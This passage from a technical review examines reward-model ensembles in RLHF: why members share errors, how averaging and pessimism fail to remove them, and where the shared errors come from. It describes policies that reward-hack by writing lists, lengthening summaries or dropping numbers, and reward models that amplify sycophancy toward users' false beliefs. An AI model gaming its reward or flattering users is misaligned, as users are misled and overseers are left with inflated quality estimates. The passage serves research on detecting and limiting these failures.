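| Average | 86% | 51% | 56% |

APPO's higher average came entirely from the two button tasks, where the baseline almost always failed. On the other six tasks, APPO averaged 54 percent and the baseline 66 percent. With 500 comparisons, APPO averaged 54 percent overall and the baseline 49 percent, but APPO was ahead on only three of the eight tasks.

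Even APPO's successes are hard to attribute to reward pessimism. On two tasks it did better than IQL trained on the true reward. IQL had no reward errors to correct in those runs, so some of the difference must come from how the two methods learn a policy. The practical version of APPO lowers the values of the policy's own actions relative to those of recorded actions. A single weight controls this penalty, which guards against errors in both the rewards and the predicted consequences of actions.

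To avoid benchmarks that are insensitive to the reward, Kang and Oh chose datasets that earlier work had found impossible to learn from with random or constant rewards. But sensitivity to the reward depends on the algorithm as well as the data. APPO follows the design of adversarial methods such as ATAC, which Li and colleagues found more robust to wrong rewards than IQL on several datasets. On Li and colleagues' own Meta-World data, ATAC with wrong rewards generally matched or beat imitation.

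With only 100 comparisons, APPO could still outperform a policy trained on the true reward. It may use comparisons efficiently, or the learned reward may have little influence on its behavior in that task. Training APPO on shuffled labels would distinguish these explanations, but the published results include no such run.

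## Why do ensemble members make the same mistakes, and what can still be exploited?

A penalty for disagreement does not correct an error that every ensemble member makes. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such errors in reward models trained on human judgments, whereas Coste and colleagues had trained theirs on labels from a gold model.

### What ensembles leave in place

The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, responding helpfully in dialogue, and summarizing news articles without contradicting them. Each task and model size had 25 reward models, which differed only in their pretraining and fine-tuning seeds and were about equally accurate on held-out data. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, predicted 71.4 percent of people's choices between Reddit summaries.

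The differences were larger when one of the models selected the responses. The table shows the average scores when one of the largest reward models picks the best of 64 Reddit summaries and the others score its choice.

| Scored by | One random summary | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| The model that made the choice | 0.67 | 2.88 |
| Models with the same pretraining | 0.67 | 2.63 |
| Models with different pretraining | 0.67 | 2.35 |

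The gain from selection was only 76 percent as large when scored by models with different pretraining as when scored by the selecting model itself, and 89 percent as large when scored by models with the same pretraining. The difference is presumably error that comes from a common pretraining run. Even the 76 percent may be too high, because all 25 models learned from the same comparisons.

Eisenstein and colleagues then combined the models into ensembles of five. A larger T5 model, fine-tuned on the same comparisons, judged how often the best of 64 summaries beat an ordinary sample from the starting policy:

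| Reward | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, different pretraining | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Ensemble, different fine-tuning only | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.7% | 86.8% |
| Single model | 85.3% | | | |

Varying the pretraining of the ensemble members raised the win rate by 2.7 points when their reward estimates were averaged. The pessimistic rules did not improve on the mean here, though they did slightly better than it for the smallest models.

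Reinforcement learning optimizes harder than best-of-64 sampling and did more damage. The next table shows the judge's average score for dialogue policies trained with the smallest reward models (220 million parameters).

| Weight on KL penalty | Single model | Different fine-tuning, mean | Different pretraining, mean | Different pretraining, mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
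| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

With a weak KL penalty, the policy trained on a single reward model collapsed, while the varied ensemble lost only part of its gain. Subtracting the standard deviation made the varied ensemble worse but slightly helped the less varied one (0.24 instead of 0.04 in the last row). A second judge, a PaLM 2 model not trained on these comparisons, detected more reward hacking among policies trained with the largest reward models. The first judge probably shared some of the reward models' errors.

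In the dialogue data, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers were in list format, but after training with the varied ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post. When the policy was trained for factual consistency, its news summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, since leaving out a number avoids the risk of getting it wrong.

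These policies maximized the plain average of the members' scores, but a pessimistic rule probably would not have stopped them. Policies trained on individual members drifted in the same direction, which suggests that each member gives the behavior a high score. The minimum of their scores would then be high too. Lists are a partial exception, because only three of the five policies trained on individual members produced them about half the time. A pessimistic rule might have reduced that hack.

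### Why the members agree far from the data

Preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones. Suppose five reward models learn from this to add 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 units of reward per extra word. For a summary ten words longer than the reference, the average bonus is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so their estimates are close. At 200 extra words, the standard deviation rises to 2.8, but the average bonus rises to 20.

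The mean minus one standard deviation therefore keeps rising by 0.086 per word, and the minimum by 0.08. The mean minus half the variance stops rising, but only at 500 extra words. All three rules favor summaries far longer than anyone wants, even though disagreement grows with distance from the data. The members differ in how much reward they add per word, but all of them wrongly keep adding it however long the summary gets. The proofs do not apply here, because the true reward rises and then falls with length, and no member can represent that.

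Neural networks' scores may level off away from the training data instead of continuing in a straight line, in which case the disagreement between ensemble members may not grow. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where the choice is close, but underestimate it far from the training data. They expect the same weakness in other methods that don't account for distance from the training data, including Monte Carlo dropout.

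### How much error averaging removes

Afrin and Shihab work out the effect of shared errors in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Put the members on a common scale and write member $j$'s score for a response as $q + e_j$, where $q$ is the response's true quality and $e_j$ is an error that averages zero over the candidate responses. Suppose there are $J$ members, each error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two members' errors is $\rho$. The variance of the mean error $\bar e$ is the sum of $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, divided by $J^2$:

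$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\Big(\frac1J + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\mathrm{eff}}}, \qquad J_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

The effective size $J_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the number of independent members that would give the same error variance as the ensemble. With five members, $\rho=0.6$ and $\sigma=1$, the variance is $0.2+0.48=0.68$ and the effective size is about 1.5. Adding members cannot raise the effective size above $1/\rho$, which is 1.67 here.

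Let $D$ be the variance among the members' scores for one response, which is the quantity that a variance penalty subtracts. Its average is

$$\mathbb E[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho),$$

or 0.32 in the example. The two quantities add up to $\sigma^2$ exactly. Disagreement thus measures the part of the error that averaging already cancels, and the error that remains in the mean is the other part.

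Afrin and Shihab also bound how much best-of-$K$ can exploit the remaining error. Let $z_k$ be the mean's error on candidate $k$, and assume that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. For any $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb E\big[\max_k z_k\big] \;\le\; \frac1\lambda\log\sum_{k=1}^K \mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda z_k}\big] \;\le\; \frac{\log K}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

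The best choice of $\lambda$ turns the right side into $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. The selected response's error can't exceed the largest error among the candidates, so this also bounds how much its score overstates its quality on average. For $K=64$ and $\sigma=1$:

| Reward | Correlation | Error variance of the mean | Average disagreement | Effective size | Bound on overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
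| One model | | 1.00 | | 1 | 2.88 |
| Five models | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 | 1.29 |
| Five models | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 | 2.38 |
| Five models | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2.83 |

The ensemble whose members' estimates differ least has the largest error. With a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of members would lower the bound only to 2.23. These figures are upper limits. If one model's errors on the 64 candidates are independent and normal, the largest error averages about 2.3. The chosen candidate's true quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice the bound.

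*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the same ceiling for accuracy. In its example, with unit noise, a single evaluator is right 84 percent of the time. Five evaluators together reach 98.7 percent if their noise is independent, but only 89 percent if it has a correlation of 0.6. At that correlation, no number of evaluators can exceed 90 percent.

In this model, a disagreement penalty is useless if the errors are jointly normal, with the same variances and correlations on every response. The error of the mean is then statistically independent of the differences among members, so a response with high disagreement is no more overrated than others with the same average score, and the penalty only adds noise to the ranking. The penalty can help if disagreement is higher on responses where errors are larger.

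Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, measured how closely disagreement among ensemble members tracks their error. They fine-tuned every member from the same pretrained language model, giving each a different random output layer and a different bootstrap sample. To have known correct answers, they labeled the ensemble's training data with an "oracle" reward model, which they had trained on a full set of human comparisons between summaries.

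The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36, with 42 members, which explains about 13 percent of the variation. In a separate test with human labels, choosing which comparisons to label by disagreement worked no better than choosing at random. The ensemble's predicted preference probabilities were well calibrated overall, but disagreement was a weak guide to which predictions were wrong. Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pretrained model was the cause, and the advantage of varied pretraining in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments supports this. The correlations were measured only on summaries, and the oracle was a learned model, so any mistake it shared with the ensemble did not count as an error.

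### Why the scores alone can't identify a shared error

A better statistic than the variance would not solve the problem. Take any function $h$ of the response that averages zero over the candidates. Replace the true quality $q$ with $q+h$ and each member's error $e_j$ with $e_j-h$. Every score stays the same, because

$$(q+h) + (e_j-h) = q+e_j.$$

Both versions produce identical scores, so the mean, the minimum, the disagreement and every other quantity computed from the scores are unchanged. But the error of the mean has changed from $\bar e$ to $\bar e-h$, and no calculation on the scores can detect this change.

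If all five members of an ensemble score list-formatted answers one point higher, the lists may be one point better, or all five may be wrong. Adding a hundred more members that agreed would not show which is true. Telling which requires outside information about quality or an assumption about what the errors look like.

Outside information also contains errors. If a developer measures each member's error against a stronger evaluator, the evaluator's own error, with variance $\tau^2$, affects every measurement equally and so looks like an error the members share. With $\tau^2=0.5$, the ensemble whose mean has an error variance of 0.68 appears to have an error variance of 1.18, while its measured disagreement stays at 0.32.

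Two outside evaluators solve this if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's errors. One can measure the ensemble's errors against each evaluator, multiply the two measurements, and average the products, which removes the evaluators' noise. Such evaluators are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where a developer would need them most.

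They also tested several ways of combining real reward models. A small language model with 360 million parameters wrote up to 32 solutions to each GSM8K problem, and five reward models scored them. Of 120 test problems, picking the solution with the highest mean score solved 12. The minimum score, an uncertainty penalty and a weighting based on error correlations each solved 13, a method that models shared influences solved 11, and the best single reward model solved 9.

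None of these differences from the mean is statistically significant, but the test is too small to rule out useful ones. The confidence interval for the three rules that were ahead runs from 1.7 points worse than the mean to 4.2 points better. The language model solved only 3 percent of problems per attempt, so most test problems had no correct solution to pick. Using five reward models still raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 points over the average single model. In a related audit, four reward models had an effective size of about 1.5.

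### Where the shared errors come from

Pretraining is one source of shared mistakes. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every possible one-token answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher.

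Christian and colleagues tested whether this came from the preference data by training reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical comparisons and settings. The gap between them stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, and closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both others after 100,000. One-word answers are a narrow test, but the results suggest that five reward models built on Llama would share a bias that could not be detected by measuring their disagreement.

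Mixing model families would expose some of these biases, though language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

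Models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or an architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two good models would both give the correct answer that the key marks as wrong. Models may also agree because some wrong options are more plausible than others.

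Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how such correlations affect a panel of nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which gives the panel an effective size of 2.18 independent judges. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02 percent.

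Models from the same family had an average error correlation of 0.44, only slightly above the 0.39 for models from different families. A panel with the best model from each of the seven families had an even lower effective size, 1.93. Better aggregation methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap to what independent judges would achieve, apart from one unstable method that did better on one dataset and worse on another.

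The sentence task is partly a matter of opinion, so some of these errors may be defensible minority views. But the result also held for 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The panel's effective size there was 1.99, and it chose the better response 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 95.5 percent for its best member. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Stronger models might be no more independent, given Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy.

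Preference data is a second source of shared errors, because all members usually learn from the same comparisons. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) scores the same response with different prefixes and records which prefix gets the higher score. The base models had different patterns of preferences before preference training, but the reward models all had similar ones afterward. This is consistent with the results of Christian and colleagues, whose models also moved closer together during training. Training on the same data can replace errors that differ between models with errors they all share, and ensemble members would then disagree less without being more accurate.

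The third source is the raters. In the running example, A beat B in 540 of 900 comparisons. Suppose A agrees with a user's false belief and B politely corrects it. The lower confidence bound on A's advantage is 0.29, which correctly indicates that raters prefer A. A pessimistic learner therefore returns A, even though B is the better answer.

Collecting more comparisons makes this worse, because pessimism protects the user only while there are too few comparisons to establish the raters' preference. If A had won 24 of 40 comparisons, the same 60 percent, the lower bound would be −0.13 and the learner would return B.

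Optimization then amplifies the fitted reward's preference for agreement. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often, maximizing the fitted reward with a KL penalty of weight 0.1 makes the policy agree with the user 98 percent of the time. Replacing the fitted advantage with its lower bound of 0.29 reduces the rate only to 95 percent.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version for unlimited comparisons. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the average learned advantage of agreeing responses over correcting ones equals the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement. If it holds only approximately, the average advantage is still positive when the average log-odds exceed a term for the model's error.

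Counting wins is not enough to detect the problem, because the learned reward also depends on how strongly raters prefer each response. If raters favor agreement 55 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but favor correction 95 percent of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds for agreement are −0.11, so the learned reward scores correction higher on average even though agreement wins most pairs.

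Shapira and colleagues measured how public reward models score agreement, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first answer. For each question, they scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30 to 40 percent of questions. Best-of-n sampling made answers more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. The experiment shows that the bias exists and that optimization amplifies it. It doesn't show how much of the bias came from raters, since pretraining could also make a reward model favor agreement.

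Raters' judgment may also change with their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress could lastingly change which responses raters prefer. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and present no data.

### What could expose or limit them

An uncertainty estimate can depend directly on distance, growing as a response becomes less like the training data. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) does this by constraining a network's hidden layers to preserve distances between inputs and replacing its output layer with a Gaussian process. Far from the data, such a model reverts to treating every outcome as equally likely. In the length example, its bonus for extra words would fade out, whereas an ensemble's keeps growing. A single network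 of this kind estimated uncertainty and detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as an ensemble, both on image classification and on recognizing what users of a dialogue system want.

This works for reward models only if distance in the hidden layers corresponds to differences that matter. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) notes that the method captures only part of a model's uncertainty. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that when DPO kept policies closer to the reference, their responses moved nearer to the center of the reward model's training data, but the ensemble disagreed about them more. A developer would therefore draw opposite conclusions from distance and disagreement. Distance to a single central point is a crude measure, though, since a response can be near the average of the data and still unlike any example in it.

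A distance penalty could limit reward hacks that lead the policy to produce outputs unlike the training data, such as very long summaries. It would do little about sycophancy, because answers that agree with the user are common in that data.

*Conformal* methods set the width of a margin from a model's errors on held-out labeled examples. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) sets aside 20 percent of its training data for calibration and compares its own method with ensembles and several conformal methods. Because calibration compares predictions with labels, an error that every ensemble member shares can widen the margin. But the error has to occur in the held-out examples, which come from the original dataset, not from an optimized policy. Some conformal methods reweight these examples to resemble the policy's responses, but this requires the data to cover those responses.

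Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments give varied pretraining the most direct support, but it is expensive and doesn't remove errors that come from shared data and raters. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation among nine judges, from 0.39 to 0.20, would raise the effective number of judges from 2.2 to 3.5. Nobody has shown how to reduce the correlation that much among reward models, and choosing different brands evidently isn't enough.

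New comparisons can correct an error that all members share, if people judge the responses that exploit it. Suppose a policy starts writing lists, and raters compare 400 pairs of answers that differ only in format. If the raters are nearly indifferent, the standard error of the reward difference is about 0.1, small enough to show that the reward models are wrong to give lists a one-point bonus. Disagreement among the members wouldn't identify these pairs, because they all favor lists. Sampling from the latest policy, as Wolf and colleagues did, would find them. But if the raters themselves are biased, for example toward answers that agree with them, new comparisons from similar raters would have the same bias. Correcting it would take raters with different incentives or better ways to check the facts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person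 who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. If so, having someone else rate them would help.

Once a developer has identified a bias, a penalty can target it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. The change subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for agreeing responses whenever optimization would otherwise favor them. It requires a detector that recognizes both explicit and implicit agreement, and a policy trained against the detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the correction in training.

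Checking answers with a program avoids the raters' biases but covers only what the program checks. The news summaries that lost their numbers show the danger of rewarding one property, though their factual-consistency score came from a learned model rather than an exact check. Verification can also measure an ensemble's shared error. Afrin and Shihab used exact answers to GSM8K problems as one of two outside evaluators, but with 80 pairs of solutions their guarantee was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.
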